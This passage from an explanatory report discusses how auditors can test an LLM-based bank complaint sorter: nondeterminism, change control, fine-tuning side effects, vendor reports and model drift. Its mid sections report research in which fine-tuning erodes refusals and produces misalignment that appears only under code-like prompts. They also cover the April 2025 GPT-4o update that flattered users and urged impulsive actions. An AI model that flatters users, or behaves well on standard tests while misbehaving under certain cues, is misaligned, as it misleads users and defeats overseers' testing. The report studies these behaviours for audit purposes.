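Thinking Machines fixed this by rewriting the three operations that add up long lists of numbers so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts then came out identical, but the fix made the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one processor, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of the fix, compared with 26 seconds under the default settings.

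Other engineers have reported similar results. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes tests of a deterministic mode in SGLang, a program for running language models. Across 50 trials, the normal mode gave as many as 18 different outputs in one test, while the deterministic mode gave a single output in every test.

### What this means for testing the sorter

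The Feynman result probably overstates the problem for the sorter, because the sorter only has to name a queue. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation in token probabilities across several processors, models and batch sizes. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. At temperature zero, a small variation changes the answer only if the two leading tokens have nearly equal scores, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out. A clear demand for compensation would therefore go to the same queue every time, but a letter for which two queues have nearly equal scores might not. The risk is greater if the sorter writes out its reasoning before choosing a queue, because an early difference in wording can lead to a different conclusion.

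Running a borderline complaint once may not reveal the less common answer. Suppose the sorter sends a particular letter to the wrong queue in eight of every 1,000 runs, the same split as in the answers about Feynman's birthplace. An auditor would have to put that letter through the sorter 373 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error.

Varying answers also weaken reperformance, which the PCAOB ranks as the strongest kind of test. If a tester reruns a complaint from March and gets a different queue, somebody may have changed the sorter, or the server may have been busier in March. To judge how the sorter performed in March, the tester should assess the queue recorded at the time, because that is where the complaint went.

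Small numerical differences have less effect on estimates of the overall misrouting rate. If they push some borderline letters into the right queue and others into the wrong one, the rate may barely change, and a random sample of recorded decisions already includes this variation. Consistency can still matter to an auditor in itself. Whenever an auditor tests whether a control worked, *ISA 330*, an international standard for auditing accounts, requires evidence of how consistently the company applied it.

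Repeatable answers are not necessarily correct. A deterministic mail sorter could misroute the same letter every time. Different answers can also both be correct, as "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are for Feynman's birthplace.

### Where the method still works

The bank could meet most of the PCAOB's conditions if it ran the sorter itself. The hypothetical bank rents its model, so it would first have to switch to one whose weights it can hold. It would then keep the weights on its own servers, restrict access to them, keep the prompt, settings, document store and tools unchanged, and use a deterministic serving mode. Thinking Machines notes that different hardware or software versions may still produce different numbers, so the bank should record the versions it uses and keep them unchanged too.

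With this arrangement, the auditor can test for changes directly by rerunning, say, 200 randomly chosen complaints from the baseline period, with everything the sorter received at the time. A single answer that differs from the original shows that something has changed, even if all the hashes match. If all 200 answers match, the auditor can be 95% confident that the sorter would now route fewer than 1.5% of that period's complaints differently. Software can compare the answers, so nobody has to reread the letters.

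The slower serving would probably matter little to a bank with 5,000 complaints a month. Leaving the sorter unchanged may be a bigger problem. If staff discover that it misreads complaints about card fraud and correct the prompt, the auditor can no longer rely on the baseline and has to test again. The bank should still make the correction, but benchmarking gives it a small incentive to wait.

### Old results and new complaints

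B33 requires auditors to establish a new baseline eventually, even if the program has not changed. The timing depends on the circumstances, including the strength of the IT controls and the consequences of an error. The consulting firm Protiviti (2022) reports that three years is generally considered appropriate, or less if the company makes significant configuration changes.

Auditors must also consider whether the control is sensitive to business factors that may have changed. In the PCAOB's example, a control was designed on the assumption that a file would contain only positive amounts. It stops being effective when negative amounts begin to appear, even though nobody has changed the program. This example, from a 2007 standard, is an early description of input drift.

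The assumption in that example is easy to check, since anyone can search the file for negative amounts. The sorter's assumptions about complaints are implicit in its weights, and nobody has a list of them. COSO describes two similar failures, neither of which required a change to the model. In the first, an accounting team used generative AI to record expected expenses from past invoice patterns. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the model failed to record the necessary monthly expense, and the team found the omission only when it analysed variances at month end. In the second, a tool misread the unfamiliar phrasing in a vendor's new contract template as "no discount".

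A system's error rate can rise simply because a familiar kind of input becomes more common. The legal team's clause finder was accurate on clean PDFs but much worse on scanned faxes. Suppose the sorter likewise misroutes 1% of typed complaints and 11% of scanned handwritten ones. If a tenth of complaints are handwritten when the auditor sets the baseline, the overall error rate is 2%. If the bank then closes its online complaints form and half of all complaints arrive handwritten, the rate rises to 6%. Neither the hash check nor the retest would detect the increase, because every hash still matches and all 200 old complaints still go to the same queues.

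An auditor who had measured the two rates separately could calculate the new total from the new mix without reading another letter. That would not work for complaints about a fee that didn't exist at the baseline, because nobody has measured how the sorter handles them. KPMG's advice on AI in financial reporting includes periodic model validation and continuous testing of performance and accuracy, neither of which depends on a change to the model. For the sorter, this means reading some new complaints even in a year when the auditor can prove the system has not changed.

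## Testing how changes are approved, from retraining to fine-tuning

If somebody has changed the sorter since its last test, the auditor can no longer rely on the baseline but can still check whether the bank handled the change properly. Auditors are used to this work and often find problems. KPMG's *IT controls and ICFR* (2024) cites a study of Sarbanes-Oxley disclosures in which IT problems had become the issue auditors named most often in adverse opinions on internal control. KPMG says one common weakness is that developers can release their own changes.

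### One change, from request to record

Suppose staff notice that the sorter often misroutes complaints about card fraud, and the model team proposes to fine-tune the model on 300 of them. The steps below follow the IIA's 2020 guide, *IT Change Management, 3rd Edition*, which the *4th Edition* (2026) has replaced.

The complaints team files a request that describes the change and the reason for it, with a test plan and a rollback plan for returning to the previous version if the new one fails. Somebody then assesses the impact, including the cost, the benefits and any effect on regulatory compliance. For this change, they might conclude that it affects only complaints about card fraud.

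A change advisory board of business and IT leaders authorises the change, rejects it or asks for more information. Internal auditors may attend as non-voting members. The model team then fine-tunes the model and tests the result away from the live system. After a further approval, someone outside the development team deploys the new version. Staff check whether the change worked and how it differed from the plan, then close the request. If the change failed, they follow the rollback plan.

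In this sequence, the board authorises the fine-tuning before the new version exists, so its members can judge only a description of it. The approval just before release is the first that can draw on test results, so an auditor interested in the sorter's behaviour should examine that approval most closely.

Staff may fix an urgent fault without the usual wait, but the bank needs a procedure for deciding what counts as an emergency. Afterwards, reviewers check whether staff followed that procedure and what the change did. For the sorter, the safest emergency fix is usually to restore an earlier version, because it has a test record, while a version fine-tuned overnight would have almost none.

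### Checking the list, then the changes on it

The auditor first needs a complete list of changes. A sample drawn from the bank's change requests misses any change that nobody requested, so the auditor has to start from the live system and work back to the approvals. The IIA also wants management to routinely monitor the live system for changes and match each one to an approval.

Suppose the sorter's log stores the model's identifier and a hash of the prompt with every routing decision. The auditor goes through the year's log in date order and finds 15 points where either one changed, but the change list has only 12 approved changes. One of the other three was a fine-tuned model that a contractor loaded without a request. The remaining two were an engineer's unrecorded return to the previous version and the switch back two days later. An auditor who only counted distinct versions would have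 found the contractor's model but missed the engineer's changes, because the previous version was already on the list.

The provider's invoices for training jobs are a useful cross-check because the provider charges for a job whether or not anyone filed a request. Neither the log nor the invoices would show a change that the provider made under an existing identifier.

With a complete list, the auditor can trace individual changes to their evidence. The minimum checks in the IIA's guide are authorisation, separation of duties, testing, approval to release and the handling of emergency changes. For a fine-tuned model, the auditor should also confirm that the test results belong to the version that went live, because a team may train several candidates on the same data, test one and release another.

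Auditors usually test two to four items for a monthly control. That would leave most of the 12 approved changes unexamined, so the auditor should check all 12.

The change success rate, a common performance measure, can also mislead. The IIA's guide describes it as the percentage of changes that did not cause outages, impaired service or unplanned work. A new version that misroutes twice as many complaints as the old one, but does not crash, counts as a success until somebody notices the errors.

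### What the impact assessment assumes

An approval is evidence about how the changed system will behave only if the approvers can predict the change's effects from its description. If they can, they can test the affected part and assume that the rest works as before.

Programmers can often predict which parts of conventional software a change will affect, because they divide a program into modules that exchange data in defined ways. Before changing the module that calculates late fees, a programmer can search for every other module that uses its result and test those too. The prediction sometimes fails, and the IIA's guide warns that correcting one application can have unintended consequences for others, but the search still gives the programmer a list of places to look.

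A language model has no such list, because the same weights take part in every answer. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the model's error on the training examples. Write θ for the weights, L for the error on the 300 card-fraud letters and η for the size of the step. The gradient ∇L records how much L would change if each weight rose slightly. One step of basic training is then:

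θ_new = θ − η∇L

Now take a letter x about a mortgage, which isn't in the training data, and write s(x) for the score the model gives to the regulated queue. For a small step, the score changes by approximately:

Δs(x) ≈ −η ∇s(x) · ∇L

The effect of card-fraud training on mortgage letters is zero only if the gradients for the two tasks are at right angles, and nothing in the training makes them so. The effect may be tiny, or even an improvement, but an approver can't work it out from the statement "we trained it on card fraud".

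Training only a few weights doesn't confine the effect either. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) used a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, here less than half a percent of the model's size. The model still uses the add-on to process every input, and the adapted models gave different answers on subjects outside their training.

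Some advice to auditors already includes wider tests. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, warns that a model may behave differently after retraining without clear documentation. It recommends testing updated models on known data and scenarios to find anything that has got worse.

### Harmless training data that weakens safety

The best-known evidence that fine-tuning has side effects comes from research on refusals. AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers have repeatedly found that later fine-tuning for another purpose makes the models less likely to refuse them.

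In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on ordinary collections of instructions and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories. Another model, GPT-4, scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of responses that received the worst score.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
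|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct, which pairs text with images | 0% | 18.8% |

The damage was consistently worse in some categories, such as malware and fraud. Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally did more harm, but an approver would probably consider a change to either setting routine. Mixing 250 examples of safe behaviour into the Alpaca data reduced the GPT-3.5 Turbo figure to 21.8%, still about four times the original rate.

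Those models are old, but the effect has persisted in newer ones. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) compares two medical models with the general models they were built from. On its safety score, where higher is safer, the smaller model fell from 5.60 to 4.50 and the larger from 6.40 to 4.85. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning on mathematics, medicine and general instructions improved task performance but reduced refusals. A team that tested only task performance would have seen an improvement. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Safety Offset Learning*, that using harmless training data does not guarantee that a model stays safe.

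The effect varies widely in size and direction. Paramkusham trained three small models on healthcare, legal and financial data in 216 runs. In the two models that had safety training, the share of harmful requests they failed to refuse rose by only 3.3 percentage points on average. On a test of common misconceptions, one model's score fell about six points after healthcare or finance training, while another's rose about two after legal or finance training. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) likewise reports that medical fine-tuning made one model safer and several others less safe.

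In Paramkusham's experiments, mixing general safety examples into the training data increased failure to refuse by 9.6 points on average. Qi and colleagues had used a similar remedy in their 2023 paper, and a board that had read only that paper might reasonably have approved the remedy as a safeguard.

These results all measure refusals or general knowledge, not the routing of complaints, and a sorter that can only name a queue has little opportunity to help a fraudster. The results are still relevant to the sorter because they show that training for one purpose can unintentionally change other behaviour, by an amount that depends on the model.

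### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models went on to write insecure code, as expected, but they also behaved in toxic and harmful ways when asked questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same kind of insecure code when the user had asked for it for teaching purposes.

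A bank is unlikely to train its sorter on bad examples deliberately, but it could do so by accident, for instance if a contractor labeled the letters from an outdated list of queues. Most of the data would still be correct, so one might expect the good examples to outweigh the bad.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested that expectation. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, training three models for each proportion. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, the models gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to the same questions to format the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3%. After further training on as many as 10,000 harmless conversations, a model could appear aligned on the standard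 questions but still misbehave when the prompt resembled code.

The follow-up also revised one of the reassuring results from 2025. GPT-4.1 did misbehave after training on the insecure code for teaching when the test questions contained cues from the training data. The earlier test missed this because its questions had no such cues.

These experiments used artificial data, and Dubiński and colleagues describe their setup as small-scale. But the results suggest that a release test (the fixed set of behavioural tests a new version must pass before it goes live) should include cases that look like the training data but concern something else. If all 300 card-fraud letters came through the bank's mobile app, testers should also try mortgage and overdraft complaints sent through the app.

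### How well release tests predict side effects

Even a release test that covers the right behaviour can give an unreliable result. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines chance details such as the order of the examples. They gave the models 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a model complied with 73% or 82% of them, depending on the seed. The bank would describe those runs identically in its records, so a test of one is limited evidence about another. Fraser and colleagues also found that the same fine-tuned model could score differently when they repeated the test.

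Small tests add sampling error. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses 72 questions based on Betley and colleagues' work, with one answer to each, and classifies a model as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers are misaligned, which means at least five. If each answer had an independent 8% chance of being misaligned, the model would still give fewer than five misaligned answers about 31% of the time.

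The scoring can also go wrong. Paramkusham's software recognised refusals by phrases such as "I can't", but it matched only straight apostrophes and one model used curly ones. It therefore counted many refusals as compliance, which made the model's safety appear to collapse. An auditor who read only the summary of a release test would miss a fault like that, but would probably spot it by reading a few dozen of the answers.

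A lower average error rate can hide new errors that matter. Suppose the old sorter misroutes 250 of 5,000 complaints and the new one misroutes 200. The approval paper shows the error rate falling from 5% to 4%, but the new version may have corrected 130 old errors and introduced 80 new ones, all of which could be regulated complaints about mortgages. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied such new errors in successive releases of open models. On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 121 and 296, and the new versions failed between 17 and 40 of those.

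Sheng and Lu also looked for a warning sign that would identify such cases when the right answer isn't known. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures of how far the two versions differed helped more often on harder mathematics and code. No sign was best for every task or update. The sorter's choice among queues resembles a multiple-choice question, so the bank could reasonably start by rereading the complaints on which the new version is least confident.

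Side effects are partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how well it would score on individual questions afterwards. Fraser and colleagues found that training a model on its own answers did far less damage than training it on answers people had written, so the novelty of the data also helps predict side effects. With tools like these, impact assessments might eventually identify where to look for side effects. For now, a change request that reads "fine-tune on 300 complaints" contains almost none of the information needed for such a prediction.

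### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is a well-documented case of a change that passed through review and still went wrong. OpenAI released it over 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

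The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. An impact assessment of each change alone would have missed this.

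| Check before release | Outcome | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of questions, including tests of behaviour | Generally good | Favoured release |
| Safety tests, mostly for direct harm by malicious users | Did not stop the launch | Could have blocked it |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Favoured release, and OpenAI gave it great weight |
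| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | OpenAI overruled them |
| Test for flattery | OpenAI had none in its release process | None |

The experts' warning was vague. Some worried about tone and style, but flattery did not come up explicitly in their testing. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few people disliked the feel of it. It released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

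By Sunday, early use had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published the longer account on 2 May, and Willison (2025) likened it on his technology blog to a good postmortem of an outage.

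OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It began adding tests for flattery to the release process and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. After concluding that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch", it promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

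### What a control test of that release would have found

An internal auditor who picked this release for testing would have found tests completed before launch, a user trial, a decision that considered the experts' doubts, and a previous version ready to restore. OpenAI's account doesn't say whether the people who approved the release were independent of those who built it, so the auditor would have had to check. If they were, the auditor would probably have recorded no deviation. The process claim that OpenAI reviewed the update before release was true.

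OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. An auditor who tested the procedure's design by comparing the Model Spec with the list of release tests would have seen that no test covered flattery, and could have reported this as a design deficiency before anyone trained the April update.

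But that comparison would have revealed other gaps too, because the Model Spec covers many behaviours, and the auditor could not have known which gap the next update would expose. Nobody could have learned that this version flattered people without measuring its flattery or taking the expert testers more seriously.

The bank's auditors can make the same comparison for the sorter by listing the complaint rules' requirements and checking which ones the release test covers. If no test case contains an indirect request for an appeal, the bank has approved every version without knowing how it handles such requests.

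### Why the bank still needs change control

A bank that measures how the sorter behaves still needs to approve changes to it, because much of the measuring depends on change control. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of important cases and past failures and running it automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates or the main documents change. The team then accepts the new configuration or returns to the old one. This works only if someone records each change, because an unrecorded change can go live without triggering any test.

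Rollback also depends on keeping earlier versions. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o because it had kept it. A bank that overwrites its fine-tuned model each month, or keeps the weights but loses the matching prompt, may be unable to recreate the earlier version.

Restoring an old version also doesn't re-sort the complaints that the bad version has already routed. At 5,000 complaints a month, a version that stays live for four days routes about 670. If the bank recorded which version made each decision, staff can find those complaints and sort them again before the customers' deadlines pass.

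## When an outside provider changes the model

The bank's change control does not cover the company that runs the rented model, and the bank's auditors usually have no right to inspect that company's approvals or tests. Auditors faced this problem long before AI, when companies began paying outside firms to run their payrolls and data centres. They usually solve it by having one independent auditor examine the supplier and every customer's auditor read the report.

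### How auditors rely on a supplier's controls

The PCAOB's rules on suppliers apply when an outside service is part of the information system behind a company's accounts. The auditor must learn which controls the supplier runs and which the company runs over the supplier's work, then obtain evidence that the relevant controls operate effectively. The evidence can come from a report by the supplier's independent auditor (the service auditor), from tests of the company's own checks on the supplier, or from tests at the supplier itself.

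A service auditor's report is evidence that controls worked only if it includes tests, their results and an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a stated period. AI providers usually offer SOC 2 reports, which cover security and related subjects rather than accounts. Like reports on controls over accounts, they come in two types. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a single date. For example, METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers the design of security controls at METR, which evaluates AI models, as of 1 August 2025. A Type 2 report also covers how controls operated over a period. The management of ANS, a British technology company, states in its Type 2 report (2025) that the company's controls operated effectively from 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2025.

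That statement holds only if ANS's customers ran the controls that ANS assumed they would when it designed its system. A model provider might assume, for example, that its customers keep their access keys secret. When a service auditor's conclusion depends on such controls, the customer's auditor has to check that the customer runs them. The customer's auditor also considers the report's scope, the test results and the service auditor's reputation, competence and independence.

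The period covered by a supplier's report often ends before the date of the auditor's conclusion. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, its latest Type 2 report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, which leaves a six-month gap for an auditor giving a conclusion as of 31 December 2026. When the gap is significant, the PCAOB requires the auditor to ask managers whether they know of changes at the supplier. Signs of change include notices from the supplier, new contacts there, amended contracts, errors in its work and changes in the data it sends. If the risk is high enough, the auditor might also review managers' own checks, contact the supplier through the company, request more work from a service auditor or visit the supplier.

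For the complaint sorter, the most useful of these signs is a change in the data. If the sorter normally sends a fifth of complaints to the regulated queue and suddenly sends an eighth, somebody should find out why, even if the provider hasn't announced a change. Testing the bank's own checks is also promising. If bank staff regularly reread a random sample of complaints and decide where each belonged, the auditor can test that work and get evidence about the sorter's behaviour without the provider's help.

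### What the reports on AI providers cover

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria for SOC 2 reports in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. OpenAI's report covers all of these except processing integrity, the category closest to whether a system does its job correctly. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) confirms that the report includes the API, through which a bank's software would call a model. Salesforce's *SOC 3 Report* (2026), a public summary for its AI agent platform, covers security, availability and confidentiality. Anthropic lists both types of SOC 2 report but doesn't name the categories. It also lists a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI.

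None of these published descriptions mentions stable model behaviour. The security criteria do include change control, so a favourable report can support the claim that the provider authorised and tested its changes. Adding the processing integrity criteria would be of limited help, because the service auditor would judge the system against the provider's commitments, and a general-purpose provider has made no commitment to route complaints correctly.

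OpenAI's previous report covered 1 January to 30 June 2025, which includes the April release of the GPT-4o update that flattered users. The auditor could have given a favourable opinion on security, availability, confidentiality and privacy despite that release, because those subjects overlap little with how a model behaves towards users.

In October 2026, the AICPA opened a consultation on proposed revisions to the SOC 2 criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*), and KPMG expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI. The AICPA has also joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in offering a certification for AI systems and agents, which Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, describes as a review of business risk. A bank that is offered such a certificate should ask which version the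 assessors tested and whether the certificate lapses when the provider replaces that version.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Its accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%.

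The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the results showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of ability that many readers had inferred. The June version scored lower than the March version because it put formatting marks around its programs, and the test counted those programs as failures without checking whether the code was correct. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version succeeded on 70% of the problems and the March version on 52%.

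The original prime-number test had a different flaw, because all 500 numbers were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers of their own, and the March version still scored 84%. The results probably differ because Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even and easy to rule out.

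The critics were right about capability, but a control test checks behaviour. Suppose the bank's software recognises only "regulated" and the sorter starts writing "Regulated". The software could then misroute complaints even though the model classifies them as accurately as before. Similarly, GPT-4 followed an instruction to give a yes-or-no answer in square brackets 99.5% of the time in March but 0.5% in June, because it had begun to capitalise the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warned that such changes can break software built on a provider's model. An auditor should still record whether a failure was in capability or formatting, since an engineer can fix a formatting error like this one in minutes.

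Chen and colleagues also measured how much a model's answers vary when the same version is run twice, and auditors should do the same. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June. Between runs of the same version, it changed 2.8% of its answers in one case and 7.0% in the other, so chance explains only a small part of the change between March and June.

Their study compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered separately. A customer who stayed on the March version would have seen none of these changes. To learn whether a model changes under the same name, researchers have to call that name again later. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes one such test, in which Kirgis and colleagues (2026) examined ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations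 had reversed. But a change was always possible because the provider could point that name at updated versions, which a dated version name is supposed to prevent.

### One dated model, a year apart

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested a dated version of a model again after a year. The task was to screen start-ups for a venture capital fund. The model read a short pitch for a language-learning tool and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The 36 names signalled a gender and one of six origins. Three of the universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were less prominent ones in the same countries. Each run presented all 216 combinations of name and university 25 times, for 5,400 calls. In total, Facchini made 248,400 calls to models from five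 providers, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

Of the four models in the first audit, only gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under its old name a year later. Facchini sent it the same prompts and compared nine effects on the amount invested: an elite university, the founder's gender, five origins and two university countries. The effects are in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. The table gives five of the nine, with p-values for the change over the year. These come from the test that treats each founder name as the unit.

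| Effect on the amount | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 | p-value | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.084 | 0.585 |
| French name, compared with white American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.015 | 0.131 |
| Chinese university, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.039 | 0.312 |
| British university, compared with US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.102 | 0.609 |
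| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.480 | 1.000 |

A joint test of all nine effects gave a p-value of 0.005, so a difference this large would be rare if nothing had changed. The premium for an elite university fell from 16,950 to 12,966 euros.

There is good evidence that something changed, but only weak evidence about which effects did, and no single effect passes the strictest test. The amounts in calls with the same name tend to resemble each other, so 5,400 calls contain less information than 5,400 independent cases would. Testing nine effects also creates nine chances of a false alarm. Facchini corrected for this with a method that multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, and the p-value for French names rose from 0.015 to 0.131. The joint result also needs some caution, because tests of this type can find differences too readily when there are only 36 names to compare.

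The cause is also uncertain. Facchini didn't log the name of the model that answered in 2025, and no billing record for it survives, so only the collection code shows which model the calls requested. OpenAI may have changed how it served the model, or another model may have answered. Ordinary variation between runs is a less likely explanation, because a repeat five weeks after the second audit detected no change. But one repeat is too few to measure that variation properly.

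GPT-4.1 chose to invest in practically every case in both years, and only the amounts changed. An auditor who recorded only whether it invested would have found no change. This is reassuring for the sorter, because choosing a queue is more like deciding whether to invest than setting an amount in euros. However, the investment task had almost no borderline cases, while the complaints have many.

### A shared tendency and a dated measurement

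The other three models from 2025 were no longer available. Google had shut one down, Mistral had retired another, and Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini used. Facchini therefore tested the three models' successors, along with newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

All of them favoured founders from elite universities. The premium was positive in all 16 runs on the original pitch, with d between 0.17 and 0.88. In October 2026, Facchini tested six models on six different pitches and found a statistically clear premium in 33 of the 36 combinations. The three exceptions all involved one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-sol.

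The size and form of the premium varied much more. The nine effects, taken together, differed between the old and new models in all four pairs, though three of the pairs compare models tested a year apart. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about 30,400 euros more than other funded founders. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about 9,400 euros more. An auditor who tracked only the amounts paid to funded founders would have reported a large improvement.

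Facchini explains this by separating the property from the evidence for it. A property can belong to one model or to a whole class of models, perhaps because developers train them on similar data. The evidence always comes from a particular model on a particular date. If the property belongs to the class, it can remain after the provider changes the model and the evidence is out of date. The fund would still have a biased system, but its audit report would describe the bias of a model it no longer used.

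One remedy is to audit the class by testing a provider's successive models for the same property. This would help the bank with known weaknesses. If every model it has tried misses indirect requests for an appeal, the release test for the next model should include letters with such requests. Auditing the class would not support the claim that the sorter misroutes fewer than 5% of complaints, because that claim depends on the size of an effect and not just its direction.

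The evidence for persistence is also narrow. Facchini chose the elite premium partly because it was large and present across models, so its survival is weak evidence that most properties survive. Facchini developed the theory after collecting the data from the first two audits, and describes those comparisons as a consistency check, not a confirmatory test.

### How much notice providers give

Facchini coded 43 passages from the public documents and terms of the five model developers and Together AI to find out what providers promise. The table shows the minimum notice for retiring generally available models, which ranges from none to six months, and what happened to the models in the study.

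| Company | Stated minimum notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | Gave 3 months' notice for gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 |
| Google | None | Gave about 3.5 months' notice for gemini-2.0-flash |
| Mistral | 6 months | Gave 3 months' notice for mistral-large-2411 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days to redirect requests to another model | Published only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
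| Anthropic | 60 days | Had not retired the model in the study |

In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice, the company gave half of what it had promised. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut the model down on 14 January 2027. Its policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave no reason in this case. If the bank's sorter used that model, an audit conclusion as of 31 December would describe a system whose model was due to be shut down two weeks later.

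These periods apply to retirement, and customers get less warning of other changes. OpenAI states in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter a model's output. Anthropic promises that a fixed version will stay the same, but excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. In July 2026 it redeployed one model with the same weights and a new safety filter. Google began redirecting requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash on 8 October 2026 and disclosed this in its changelog. An auditor who had tested a sorter built on the older model in September and rolled the conclusion forward to December would have relied on tests of a model the sorter no longer used.

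No contract Facchini read guarantees a stable model or a notice period for a particular model. Providers make these promises in documentation that they can edit. One person coded the passages, with help from a language model. Large customers may have negotiated better terms privately.

### New York City's yearly audit

Employers in New York City that use AI to help choose whom to hire must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias. This rule, Local Law 144, has applied since July 2023. Employers can use the result as evidence for up to a year. Facchini points out that this fixed interval assumes the tool behaves much the same way throughout.

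Facchini's models screened start-ups, but the same dates can be applied to hiring. An employer whose hiring tool used one of the three discontinued models and passed an audit in mid-September 2025 would have had to replace that model by 1 June 2026 at the latest. If the employer relied on the audit for a full year, then for at least three and a half months the audit would have described a model no longer in use. More frequent audits shorten this period but don't eliminate it. If the model changes once, at a random time between audits, the evidence is out of date for an average of six months with yearly audits and six weeks with quarterly ones.

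The advantage of a fixed audit interval is that it works even if nobody notices a change. An employer that had to repeat the audit only after a change could go years without one if the provider changed the model without announcing it. The sensible rule is to repeat the audit after a known change or after a set time, whichever comes first.

### Which remedies would help

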